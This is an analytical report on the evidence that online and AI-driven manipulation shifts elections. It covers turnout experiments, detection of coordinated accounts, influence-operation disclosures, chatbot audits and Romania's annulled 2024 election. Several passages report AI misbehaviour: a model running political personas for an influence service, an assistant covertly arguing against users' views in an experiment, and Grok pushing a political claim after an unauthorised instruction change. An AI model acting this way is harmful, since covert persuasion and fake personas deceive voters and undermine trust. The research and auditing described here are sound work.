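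Because this removed both parties' advertisements at once, their effects could have cancelled out. A Cato Institute research brief reports the researchers' estimate that extra spending favouring one party would gain it at most 30 net votes per $1,000, counting both new voters and people who switched. The brief calls the impact on the election minimal at most. Yet at that upper limit, about $1.3 million of extra advertising could overturn the 40,000-vote margin in the earlier hypothetical contest. The true return is probably lower, and might fall as spending grew.

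### Trials that measured turnout

Some larger trials checked public records of who voted instead of asking people. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. About 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, checked the records of 6.3 million of these people. The message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points (standard error 0.17), while the version without pictures had an estimated effect of zero.

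The pictures also raised the share of users who clicked "I Voted" by 2.08 points, about five times their effect on actual turnout. A researcher who relied on these clicks would have overestimated the effect on turnout.

Even this large trial was only just precise enough. Its minimum detectable effect was 2.8 times the standard error of 0.17 points, or 0.48 points, which was larger than the effect it found. This was because Facebook had left only 1 per cent of users without a message, and the size of the smaller group matters much more than the total sample when measuring small effects. If the 6.3 million people had been split evenly between the message with pictures and no message, the standard error would have been about 0.04 points and the minimum detectable effect about 0.11.

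Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, estimated that two forms of the message together raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44) among 15 million people whose records they could match. Without adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimate was 0.17 points and compatible with zero.

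An experiment run by a campaign itself comes closer to testing one-sided persuasion. In 2020, the left-leaning organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertisements against Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It showed no advertisements to a randomly chosen holdout group. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared the turnout of 1.7 million targeted voters with that of 288,000 voters in the holdout group. People reached by the campaign saw an average of 754 advertisements.

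The estimated effect on average turnout was −0.06 points, with a standard error of 0.12, so there was no detectable change. But turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning to Biden, and fell by an estimated 0.3 points among those leaning to Trump. The 0.7-point difference is barely statistically significant. The researchers had planned to group people by party registration, which was missing for 72 per cent of the sample, and switched to the modelled groups after seeing data on early voting but before seeing final turnout. That timing limits the room for choosing a favourable result but does not remove it.

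These figures describe everyone Acronym tried to reach. Facebook could identify only about 60 per cent of the targeted voters, so the effect on people who saw the advertisements was probably larger, perhaps 0.7 points rather than 0.4 among those leaning towards Biden. Facebook did not reveal which voters it had identified.

### Turnout without vote choice

Matching users to voter files means finding the same person in a company's accounts and in the official list of voters. For the Facebook trials, researchers matched people by name and full date of birth, using records from 13 states that supplied both. This left out people who used nicknames online.

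In 2010, Facebook asked for a method that would protect privacy by never passing an individual's voting record to the company. *Yahtzee* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2013) describes the solution. The researchers turned each registered voter's name and birth date into a scrambled code, sorted the codes into small random groups, and told Facebook only how many people in each group had voted. Facebook sorted its users by the same rule. Over many rounds with new groups, users who had voted tended to land in groups with slightly more voters than chance predicts, so the researchers could classify most people correctly. They accepted an error rate of 5 per cent, which would shrink a measured effect by about a tenth if voters and abstainers were equally likely to be misclassified.

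Because the ballot is secret, matching people to the voter file can show whether they voted but not for whom. It therefore misses votes changed by persuasion, which may be the larger part of the influence. Suppose Acronym's advertisements reached 500,000 people who each had a 65 per cent chance of favouring Biden and 500,000 who had the same chance of favouring Trump. If the advertisements raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points in the first group and lowered it by 0.3 points in the second, Biden would gain about 1,050 net votes. If 55 per cent of all these people voted and the advertisements also persuaded 0.5 per cent of those voters to switch from Trump to Biden, the margin would move by another 5,500 votes.

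Surveys can ask about vote choice, but their samples are smaller and some people misreport. A company could instead use official returns if it randomised whole precincts rather than individuals. In the earlier example with 5,000 precincts, the unexplained swing had a standard deviation of 3 points. If a new feature went to a random half of those precincts, the standard error of the difference in A's vote share would be 3 / (0.5 × √5,000) = 0.085 points. The minimum detectable effect would be 0.24 points, small enough to detect a 0.3-point shift. The company would need to know where its users vote, and conversations between neighbours would spread the feature's influence into precincts that didn't receive it.

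### Effects beyond the people treated

A simple comparison of treated and untreated people tends to miss spillover, which is influence that spreads from treated people to others. Almost everyone in the control group in Facebook's 2010 experiment had friends who saw the message. If those friends persuaded them to vote, turnout rose in the control group too, and the 0.39-point difference between the groups does not include that rise.

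Bond and colleagues could estimate some of this spillover because Facebook knew who was friends with whom. They compared users whose close friends happened to receive the message with users whose close friends happened not to. They estimated that in 2010 the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. In 2012, the estimates were 90,000 and 180,000. The indirect totals are less certain than the direct ones because they come from multiplying a small effect per friend by millions of friendships, and in 2010 that effect was only slightly larger than chance could have produced. But spillover also appears offline. *Social networks and voter turnout* cites an experiment in which 60 per cent of the effect of a doorstep appeal passed to the other voter in the household.

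News coverage and candidates' behaviour are harder to capture. If a feed rewards angry posts, a candidate may become angrier everywhere, including on television, where people outside the experiment hear the same speeches as people in it. If a feed moves its users by 0.2 points directly, and changes in news coverage and candidates' behaviour move every voter by another 0.3, an experiment that randomises users would measure only the 0.2.

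An experiment can also overstate the net effect on the election. A rival campaign that notices a flood of hostile posts may answer with its own, which reach treated and untreated voters alike. Comparing the two groups would then measure the effect of the original posts but leave out the effect of the reply. To include such reactions, researchers would have to compare whole cities or countries with and without the system. These comparisons have few cases, and the confounding that random assignment removed can return.

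## Observing the manipulation itself: account networks and chatbot answers

Investigators can also look for manipulation while it is happening, by searching for accounts that secretly act together and by recording what chatbots tell people. These methods can establish that manipulation occurred, and sometimes who was behind it. They provide much weaker evidence of its effect on votes, because outsiders can usually see what an account posted but not who read it.

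### Finding accounts that act together

A single fake account can look ordinary, but a hundred accounts run by one operator are harder to hide because they tend to share the same links, repeat the same text, use the same sounds or post at the same moments. Researchers therefore compare accounts in pairs, connecting two accounts if they match in any of these ways and weighting the connection by the number of matches. They then discard connections that could easily be coincidence and examine the clusters that remain.

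Suppose 10,000 accounts each share 20 links, chosen independently from 10,000 equally popular ones. Two accounts will have an average of 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 links in common. But among the roughly 50 million pairs of accounts, about 35,000 will share at least two links by chance. If a researcher treated all those pairs as connected, nearly every account would be connected to some other account. If she required at least five shared links, the chance of even one false match would be little more than 1 per cent.

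Some links are more popular than others, and thousands of strangers may share the same front-page story within an hour. A better comparison shuffles who shared what while keeping each account's activity and each link's popularity fixed. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how often each pair of accounts would share the same links by chance. Even then, an improbable match means only that the two accounts did not act independently, which could be true of party volunteers, fans of a singer or the staff of a foreign propaganda agency.

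### Political videos on TikTok

Videos are harder to match than links because people trim them, add captions and record over them. *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms* (Wohlert, Vega and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem using 24,463 TikTok videos from the two weeks before Germany's European Parliament election in June 2024. Each video carried the main hashtag of at least one of nine parties.

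The researchers built seven networks of accounts. They linked two accounts if both used the same video description, web address, music track or sequence of hashtags, if their videos contained the same or overlapping speech, or if their images matched. To compare speech, the researchers counted how many edits would turn one transcript into the other. To compare images, they took a frame every three seconds and reduced it to a short code that stays similar when the picture changes only slightly.

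The researchers tried several cut-offs for the number of matches in each network and kept the one that gave the most coherent clusters, without using a formal model of chance. For hashtags and descriptions, this was ten matches. Requiring accounts to post within a few minutes of each other worked less well, because similar videos often appeared over a longer period. Trying several cut-offs is a sensible way to explore the data, but choosing among them this way favours clusters that look coordinated, so their appearance is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems.

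Some of the clusters are nevertheless suspicious. In one, every account name started with the same word. In another, most names were a woman's first name followed by digits. These accounts posted talk-show clips with slanted captions, several had videos showing the same person, and most stopped posting after the election. But the method also grouped accounts that openly campaigned for the party Volt, and accounts that used a party's hashtag to criticise it. Some videos matched only because much of the screen was black.

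Music produced the most misleading ties. TikTok suggests popular tracks to people making videos, and about half of all accounts had used the same track as another account. One large cluster formed around "L'amour Toujours", a dance song that had become popular with the German far right. Its accounts stayed active after the election and showed no clear signs of automation. Wohlert and colleagues think the song may have brought real supporters together.

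Nobody knows which of these accounts had a common operator, so nobody can calculate the method's false positive rate. Tests on vote counts have the same problem. TikTok is better able to identify common operators because it can check whether accounts share devices or internet addresses. Outside researchers had only the data its research interface supplied, which included speech transcripts for fewer than a quarter of the videos.

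### AI-written personas

Coordination detectors look for accounts that are too similar to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI weakens this signal, because a language model can make the same point in many ways and give each account its own slang, posting habits and life story. In the example with 10,000 accounts, an operator's accounts would stand out if they had five links in common, but a comparison of links would find nothing if they had none in common.

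Researchers can compare the meaning of posts instead of their wording, but this makes false matches more likely. In *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election*, Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva (2026) used software that scores how similar two posts are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. They found mostly near-copies with a cut-off of 0.90 and too many weak or accidental matches at 0.70, so they settled on 0.85 and required the posts to appear within an hour of each other. Posts by AI personas that paraphrase freely would probably have lower similarity scores, in the same range as posts by real people who happen to agree.

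The same researchers' network of fast retweets shows how ordinary politics can look coordinated. The accounts at its centre belonged mainly to politicians, news outlets, journalists and activists, most of them critical of Russia or in favour of European integration. Piras and colleagues warn that accounts sharing a post within an hour are often just following the news.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor continuously for unusual coordination and test their detectors on simulated networks of AI agents. They expect operators to respond by imitating real grassroots movements. They also warn that detectors may label real people as bots, and that political opponents could exploit such mistakes.

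Much of their article is a forecast, but some of what it describes has already happened. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial influence service had used its Claude model to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. The service used the model to decide when each persona should comment on, like or share other people's posts.

### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

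AI companies have evidence that outside researchers lack, because they can read the instructions operators typed. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but some of their work seemed aimed at domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

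AI wrote little of the Russian campaign's material. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the operators used the chatbot to update their bosses. Much of what the centre published appears to have been original research by local employees, who seem not to have known that they were working for Russians. A search for AI-written text could therefore have missed most of the campaign, which OpenAI found because the operators used ChatGPT for office work.

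According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category 5 on a six-category scale, higher than any other operation it had disrupted. The scale measures how far an operation's material spreads beyond its own accounts, so a high rating is not evidence of changed votes. The operators' reports to their bosses are also poor evidence of impact, because the operators had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

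Other disclosures show how varied these operations are. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes four case studies of covert influence. Its August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes accounts that promoted a self-styled "expert community" based in Israel. Meta, which can see followers as well as posts, reported in May 2025 that it had removed networks from China, Iran and Romania before they built real audiences.

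OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, has the clearest connection to the US midterms. It describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that tried to manipulate American debate about AI and technology policy. One group produced comments and images that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Any effect on voters would be very hard to isolate, because so many Americans already disliked data centres. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent opposed building data centres in their area.

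No single company can see a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that operators move between companies' models. OpenAI linked one of its earlier cases to an operation on Anthropic's systems only because Anthropic had published its findings. Operators who run a downloadable model on their own computers leave no record with any AI company. Social media platforms can see who viewed a post but may not know that AI wrote it, which is one reason Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory to pool such evidence. Companies also choose which cases to publish, so the number of reports is not a reliable measure of the number of operations.

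### AI-made campaign advertisements

American campaigns themselves used AI on a much larger scale. Rogelberg reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 advertisements made wholly or partly with AI for the 2026 midterms by 11 October. Campaigns and their allies had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 on such advertisements in 2024. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88 per cent of the spending. More than 70 per cent of the advertisements did not disclose the use of AI.

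In the Texas Senate race, an advertisement for Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

The true total is almost certainly higher, because AI footage that nobody notices or mentions does not enter the count. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the project's researchers followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and watched for AI visuals in the advertisements they were already tracking. They had found 33 advertisements by May and 164 by early September, though some of that growth may reflect the longer search.

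The $137 million measures spending, not AI's influence. The total includes advertisements in which AI merely replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Without AI, a campaign would probably have spent the money on a conventional advertisement, so AI's contribution is the difference between the two advertisements' effects. An experiment could measure this difference by randomly assigning voters to see an AI-made or a conventional version of the same message.

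### Russian posts and American voters in 2016

The best attempt to connect a covert operation with individual voters is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on social media. The study covered about 1,500 American Twitter users who had answered surveys in April and October 2016 and had let the researchers link their answers to their accounts. Once Twitter had identified the agency's accounts, the researchers could work out which of the agency's posts had probably appeared in each person's feed, either directly or through retweets.

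One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to posts from the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw far more of these posts than other users did. Even in the last month of the campaign, the average user was exposed to about four of them a day, compared with about 106 posts from national news media. The researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in users' opinions, polarisation or voting.

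A sample of 1,500 can exclude only fairly large effects. If half of the users had seen the posts, and users' April answers predicted 80 per cent of the variation in their October voting intentions, the minimum detectable effect would be about 3.2 percentage points. For a comparison of the most exposed 1 per cent, or 15 people, with everyone else, it would be about 16 points. These figures are only a rough guide because the researchers analysed exposure in more detail, but the study could not have detected a shift of 0.3 points. Exposure was also not random, so people who saw many Russian posts may have differed from others in ways the surveys did not capture.

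The concentration of exposure is better evidence that the Twitter operation did not decide the election than the null result is. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter at the time. In Michigan, 4.8 million people voted and Donald Trump won by 10,704 votes. If the posts persuaded one in ten of the most exposed 1 per cent of users there, about 1,000 voters would have switched. That assumption is generous, because many of those users were already strong Republicans. If the other 30 per cent of exposure was equally persuasive per post, the total rises to about 1,400. Those switches would have added about 2,900 votes to Trump's margin, roughly a quarter of his lead.

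This assumes that heavily exposed users were no more common in Michigan than elsewhere. It also leaves out the agency's activity on Facebook and Instagram, and the Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole and released. The same reasoning may not hold for a future election. Schroeder and colleagues argue that cost and the slow pace of human work limited the 2016 operation, and that AI could remove both limits. If AI accounts spread exposure across most users instead of concentrating it on a few, exposure data alone would no longer rule out a decisive effect.

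### Influence between users in Moldova

Piras and colleagues tried to measure influence without a survey, by checking whether people on X adopted political positions they had encountered there. They studied Moldova's 2024 presidential election, which was largely a contest over whether the country should move closer to the European Union or to Russia. They used an AI model to label each post as for or against either side, and it agreed with human experts on more than 90 per cent of a test sample. They counted a user as exposed to a position if someone the user had retweeted had expressed it earlier.

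Exposure to pro-European posts raised the probability that a user's next post was also pro-European by an estimated 22 percentage points. The estimated increase was about 25 points each for anti-European and anti-Russian posts, and 52 points for pro-Russian posts.

These effects are implausibly large, most likely because people retweet those they already agree with. A user who favours the European Union will retweet other supporters and later write a supportive post of her own, even if none of them influenced her. Piras and colleagues tried to adjust for this using the content and emotional tone of users' and their contacts' posts, but this works only if the posts reveal everything important about a person's existing views. They also adjusted for the text of the post whose position they wanted to explain, which could distort the estimate if exposure affected that text.

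The pro-Russian figure is based on 21 exposed cases, and Piras and colleagues advise caution about it. They report it as 0.517 ± 0.0002, but the ±0.0002 seems to reflect only how much the result varied across ten runs of the software. A proportion near one half, estimated from 21 cases, has a standard error of about 11 percentage points from chance alone.

Even a sound estimate would have described only what people posted, and many of them may not have been Moldovan voters. About three quarters of the posts on X were in English and only 7 per cent in Romanian, Moldova's official language. On Facebook, 80 per cent were in Romanian, but the data did not show who had shared whose posts, so the researchers could not include Facebook in this analysis.

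### Asking chatbots the same questions every day

Anyone can examine a chatbot's answers by asking it questions, though there is no network of accounts to find. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the US election and asked each in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 prompts. Some versions added an instruction such as "explain your reasoning", and others told the model something about the user, such as "I am a Democrat".

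Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers might change with the news from questions whose answers should stay about the same throughout the campaign. If an answer that should be stable suddenly changes, someone has probably altered the model or the software around it. They found both gradual drifts and abrupt shifts. Some coincided with updates the companies had announced, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but appeared across many questions.

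Audits are good at detecting mild changes like these. Suppose a model favours candidate A in half of its answers to a set of questions. An auditor who collects 10,000 independent answers before an update and 10,000 after it can reliably detect a shift of about 2 percentage points or more. She would need as many voters to measure a change in votes that precisely, and recruiting voters is much harder than collecting chatbot answers. But an audit has to happen during the campaign, because companies may later change or withdraw the models.

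Cen and colleagues also looked for views that the models would not state directly. Many models refused to predict the winner, but they would estimate how different groups of voters would answer an exit poll. Suppose a model estimates that 70 per cent of Harris voters, 30 per cent of Trump voters and 52 per cent of all voters would name a certain issue as important. If *w* is the share of voters who chose Harris, and everyone else chose Trump, then

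70*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 52,

which gives *w* = 0.55, an implied Harris win. The models turned out to be inconsistent, with some exit-poll questions implying a Harris win and others a Trump win. An investigator who asked only one such question could easily have announced a hidden bias that another question would have contradicted.

### Audits of accuracy

Other audits, such as the Princeton one that Bode and Groome describe, check whether answers are correct. The Princeton audit found errors in about 5 to 8 per cent of answers. At that rate, if the 8 per cent of adults who used chatbots for election information had each asked one practical question about voting, 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of all adults would have received a wrong answer. Far fewer would have lost their vote, since many would have noticed the mistake or received correct information elsewhere. The language of the question also affected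 whether Google showed an AI summary, so Spanish and English speakers may have differed in how often they saw one as well as in how accurate it was.

Bode and Groome also describe a study by Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, in which six chatbots did well at rejecting election conspiracy theories. However, Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center found ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not refuse to create images based on such theories, including images of election workers stuffing ballot boxes.

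An accuracy audit would not catch a chatbot that truthfully lists only candidate A's achievements and only candidate B's scandals. To find this slant, an auditor has to ask equivalent questions about both candidates and compare what the answers include and leave out. Even then, a difference might reflect the candidates' records rather than bias in the chatbot.

### What audits miss

An auditor usually sees the answers a chatbot gives when it has no information about the user. Cen and colleagues found that every model's answers changed to some degree when the question included the user's party or ethnicity. Among the models they analysed first, the answers from Google's Gemini changed most, followed by those from Anthropic's Claude and then OpenAI's GPT models. Real users seldom state such details in their questions, but a chatbot with a memory may accumulate much more information about them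 over months of conversation. Even an auditor who invents a few hundred such users cannot reproduce the histories of millions of real ones.

In the covert persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant argued against whatever view of basic income the user already held, so an auditor with no recorded opinion could not have received the same treatment. Even if she had obtained everyone's conversations and averaged them, the arguments for and against basic income would have partly cancelled out, and the assistant might have looked balanced.

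Long private conversations are also difficult to audit, because each answer depends on what came before. Using fixed questions lets an auditor compare answers from one day to the next, but Cen and colleagues note that it also prevents the auditor from following up on a suspicious reply. They published their questions, which lets other researchers check the work but would also let a company train its model to answer those questions well.

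The best-known case of a chatbot promoting a political claim was discovered without an audit. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company corrected the instructions and began publishing them.

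People noticed because the remarks were obviously out of place and Grok replied publicly on X, where anyone could take a screenshot. If the same instruction had applied only to private questions about South Africa, each user would have seen a single slanted answer with nothing to compare it with. An audit might have caught the change if its questions covered South Africa and the change lasted long enough, but an audit limited to questions about American elections would probably have missed it.

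### How many voters ask chatbots

Estimates of how many people use AI for election information depend on the question asked. Van Green reports that 8 per cent of US adults had used chatbots for information about the midterms, and most of them had asked about candidates or issues. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, by caucusai, reports that 15 per cent of the 1,892 registered voters in a May poll planned to seek political information from chatbots. One in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, according to an American Association of Political Consultants Foundation survey cited by Xinhua.

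The gap between 8 and 15 per cent is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is only about one point either way for the lower figure. The polls covered different groups, and people do not always do what they plan. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of deliberate chatbot use because it describes what people said they were doing.

Many more people come across AI-written election information without looking for it. In the consultants' survey, about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. Someone who searches for a candidate's name and reads the summary at the top may not think of this as using AI, and their answer to a question about chatbots would not include it.

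Conversation logs don't depend on what people remember or admit. Bode and Groome report that 5 to 18 per cent of queries are political, based on logs from Grok and from ChatGPT users who had donated their conversations. But neither group of users is typical, because Grok is built into a social network full of political argument, and people who agree to share their conversations may avoid sensitive subjects.

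The share of queries that are about politics also differs from the share of voters who ask about it. If 10 per cent of queries are political, every user might ask about politics occasionally, or a tenth of users might ask about nothing else. The first pattern would expose ten times as many people, and many of them would probably be less committed to a party. To distinguish the two patterns, a researcher would need to know which queries came from the same person. To estimate an effect on votes, she would also need to know what the chatbot answered.

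## Romania 2024: an election annulled over online manipulation

In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after its first round because of online manipulation. The judges had evidence of manipulation, some of it disputed, but no estimate of how many votes it had changed.

### From 5 per cent to first place

*TikTok in Romania* (Munger, 2024) reports that Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, was polling at 5 per cent only months before the vote. On 24 November he came first with 22.94 per cent, or more than 2 million votes. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right reformist, took the other place in the run-off, beating Marcel Ciolacu, the Social Democratic prime minister, by about 2,700 votes.

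The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes what followed. On 28 November, the Supreme Council of National Defence reported cyberattacks and said that TikTok had given one candidate, clearly Georgescu, massive exposure and preferential treatment. Romania Insider's *Romania’s Constitutional Court issues unprecedented ruling to recount all votes cast* (2024) reports that the Constitutional Court had meanwhile ordered a full recount because of a separate complaint, in which a losing candidate alleged fraud in Lasconi's votes. The court validated the result on 2 December.

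Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence documents behind the Council's statement. On 6 December, after run-off voting had begun abroad, the judges unanimously annulled the whole election and ordered a new one.

### What investigators confirmed

The best-documented part of the campaign is its organisation on the messaging app Telegram. *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024), by DFRLab, a US group that investigates online influence, describes a channel called Propagator that supplied supporters with more than 1,800 photos and videos. The channel had almost 8,000 subscribers at its peak and directed them to a separate group for each of Romania's 41 counties. Moderators told volunteers to edit the clips before posting them so that TikTok would not treat them as spam. DFRLab saved much of this material before the channel's owners deleted it. It also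 notes that such coordination is not illegal in itself, and many of the volunteers may have been sincere.

The evidence on paid promotion is more mixed. ABC News' *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards* reports an allegation in the declassified files that TikTok influencers received $381,000 to promote Georgescu. DFRLab found that influencers hired through the online marketplace FameUp promoted his message without disclosing the payments. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign in which influencers praised an ideal candidate without naming anyone. It also cites evidence that people used TikTok's virtual gifts, which cost real money, to boost political livestreams.

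TikTok (2024) confirmed that fake accounts had tried to influence Romanian voters, but not all of them supported Georgescu. The table shows four of the networks TikTok removed. The follower count for the largest network comes from VSquare, an investigative news site.

| Whom the network promoted | Accounts | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| Georgescu | 78 | 1,781 |
| Mainly AUR, a nationalist party, and to a smaller extent Georgescu | 27,217 | 70,800 |
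| Mircea Geoană, an independent | 12 | 1,704 |
| Nicolae Ciucă, of the National Liberal Party | 21 | 123 |

The accounts in the largest network posted comments rather than videos. A seller of fake engagement ran them for a client TikTok could not identify. The accounts' follower counts may understate their reach, because comments appear under other people's videos and can help a topic trend.

### What remained an allegation

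The best-known claim in the declassified documents is that more than 25,000 accounts took part in a coordinated campaign on TikTok (Šlerka and Stănoiu, 2024, *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania’s Far-Right Candidate*). TikTok told Romanian authorities and the European Commission that it had neither found nor seen evidence of such a network, according to internal documents published by Republicans in the US House of Representatives (quoted in bne IntelliNews, *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*).

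The network of 27,217 accounts is about the size the intelligence services reported, but that doesn't confirm their findings, because TikTok judged that it mainly promoted AUR, which had its own candidate, George Simion. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since TikTok could be fined for missing a large campaign and the services were defending their own findings. Goanta and colleagues note that the services have not made clear how they investigated the platform, so outsiders can't check their figure.

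Outside researchers could confirm suspicious accounts only a few dozen at a time. *Skirting the Rules*, by the Berlin-based group Democracy Reporting International, describes how the group flagged 47 accounts in late November 2024 and another 48 a week later. TikTok removed 41 of the first batch and 42 of the second.

The claim that Russia was behind the campaign had even less support when the court ruled. DFRLab reported in December 2024 that nobody had found ties to Russian-affiliated groups, and that the intelligence agencies had offered no concrete evidence for their main allegations.

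DFRLab's own evidence of automated engagement is suggestive but not conclusive. Likes on some of Georgescu's videos rose without a matching rise in views, and shares came in regular pulses. However, DFRLab took these figures from a commercial analytics service, and the pulses could also reflect how often the service collected its data. His account's followers grew by 2,541 per cent in November, even though he posted fewer videos than in October. Part of that growth resulted from his success, because November includes the six days after he won the first round, when many people were looking him up.

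### How much of it was AI

The court annulled the election partly because of the non-transparent use of artificial intelligence. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the ruling without identifying any chatbot, deepfake or AI-written text. The known campaign relied mostly on volunteers who edited clips with ordinary video apps and influencers who took money to post. Some of the likes and comments may have been automated, but a simple script can produce those without AI.

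TikTok's recommendation system is the main exception. If fake engagement led it to show Georgescu to more people, an AI system distributed the campaign. DFRLab describes how the Romanian news outlet Recorder tested whether this was possible. An entrepreneur invented a politician, used code to push a video about him to a million views in an hour, and got the fictional name into TikTok's search suggestions. The test is good evidence that the system was easy to manipulate, but it doesn't show how many voters saw Georgescu because of such manipulation, or even how many of the million views came from real people.

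### How many votes would have mattered

Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. If the voters won over by the manipulation would otherwise have stayed at home or backed minor candidates, it would have had to win Georgescu more than 350,000 votes, about one in six of his total, to put him in the run-off. If those voters would instead have split evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu, about 234,000 would have been enough. The manipulation could have determined his opponent with a much smaller effect, by taking just 3,000 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi.

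The two summaries of the court's ruling and the accounts by TikTok and DFRLab contain no estimate to compare with these thresholds. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024) concludes that nobody can know whether stronger measures by TikTok would have changed the result.

The intelligence documents also alleged that hackers had launched 85,000 attacks on election infrastructure. The recount of paper ballots could not detect persuasion, but it should have exposed any attack that altered the totals.

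Exposure is just as hard to establish from public figures. DFRLab counted 1.4 billion views for the campaign's twelve main hashtags, while Romania has 19 million people. Some of those views came from abroad, many were repeats, and views of a video with several hashtags may have been counted several times.

Comparing counties would not have helped much. Suppose a researcher knew what share of voters used TikTok in each of the 41 counties, that this share had a standard deviation of 5 points, and that Georgescu's vote varied by another 5 points for unrelated reasons. By the formula used for precincts, the minimum detectable effect would be about 44 points among TikTok users. If half of all voters used TikTok, that is 22 points of the national vote, or nearly all of Georgescu's support. The researcher could not instead compare counties with and without Telegram groups, because every county had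 one.

Age is a little more informative. DW's *Did TikTok influence Romania's presidential election?* (2024) reports that just under a third of voters aged 18 to 24 chose Georgescu, compared with 23 per cent of all voters. Young people's greater use of TikTok could explain the gap, but so could their differences from their parents in income, job prospects and loyalty to the old parties. Young voters also can't account for most of his support, since they would have supplied about 3 of his 23 percentage points if they cast a tenth of all votes.

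Romanians living abroad gave him about 43 per cent of their votes. Many of them may follow politics at home mainly through social media, which could explain why he did better abroad than at home. But the diaspora favoured nationalist candidates before this campaign. In the 2020 parliamentary election, AUR's share of the vote abroad was more than twice its share at home.

### Protest votes and missed voters

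Business Day's *How Calin Georgescu's TikTok presence rocked the Romanian election* (2024) quotes a description of Georgescu's support as "an anti-system, revenge vote" against the big parties. The cost of living dominated the election, and Romania had the EU's largest share of people at risk of poverty. A week after the first presidential round, three nationalist parties together won about 32 per cent of the vote in the parliamentary election, which the court did not annul.

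That is good evidence of a large protest vote, but it doesn't explain why so many protest voters chose Georgescu over Simion, who was already well known but finished fourth with about 14 per cent. Online promotion could have moved voters from one nationalist to the other, so the manipulation could have decided the result while leaving the total nationalist vote almost unchanged.

The polling miss of about 18 points is a poor measure of the campaign's effect. European Pravda's *How TikTok and Telegram's influence helping overthrow Romania's "old guard"* (2024) reports that even the exit polls put Georgescu third. As in Slovakia, late persuasion cannot explain an error in the exit polls, so his supporters must have been harder to reach or less willing to answer truthfully. The same problem probably affected the pre-election polls. Some of the 18 points may still reflect a real late surge, but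 nobody has a reliable way to tell how much.

### Does a court need proof that the result changed?

The Venice Commission's code of good electoral practice, a European standard, allows a court to annul an election if irregularities *may have* affected the outcome, even without proof that they did. Austria's Constitutional Court applied a similar test in 2016. It ordered a new presidential run-off because officials had mishandled about 78,000 postal votes in a contest decided by fewer than 31,000, although nobody had shown that any of those postal votes were false.

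The Austrian judges could compare the number of affected ballots with the margin, but the Romanian judges had no count of affected votes. Lasconi and Ciolacu were 2,700 votes apart, so manipulation could have changed who reached the run-off. But almost any campaign that reaches millions of people could move that many votes, so annulling an election whenever manipulation might have changed the result would put every close election at risk.

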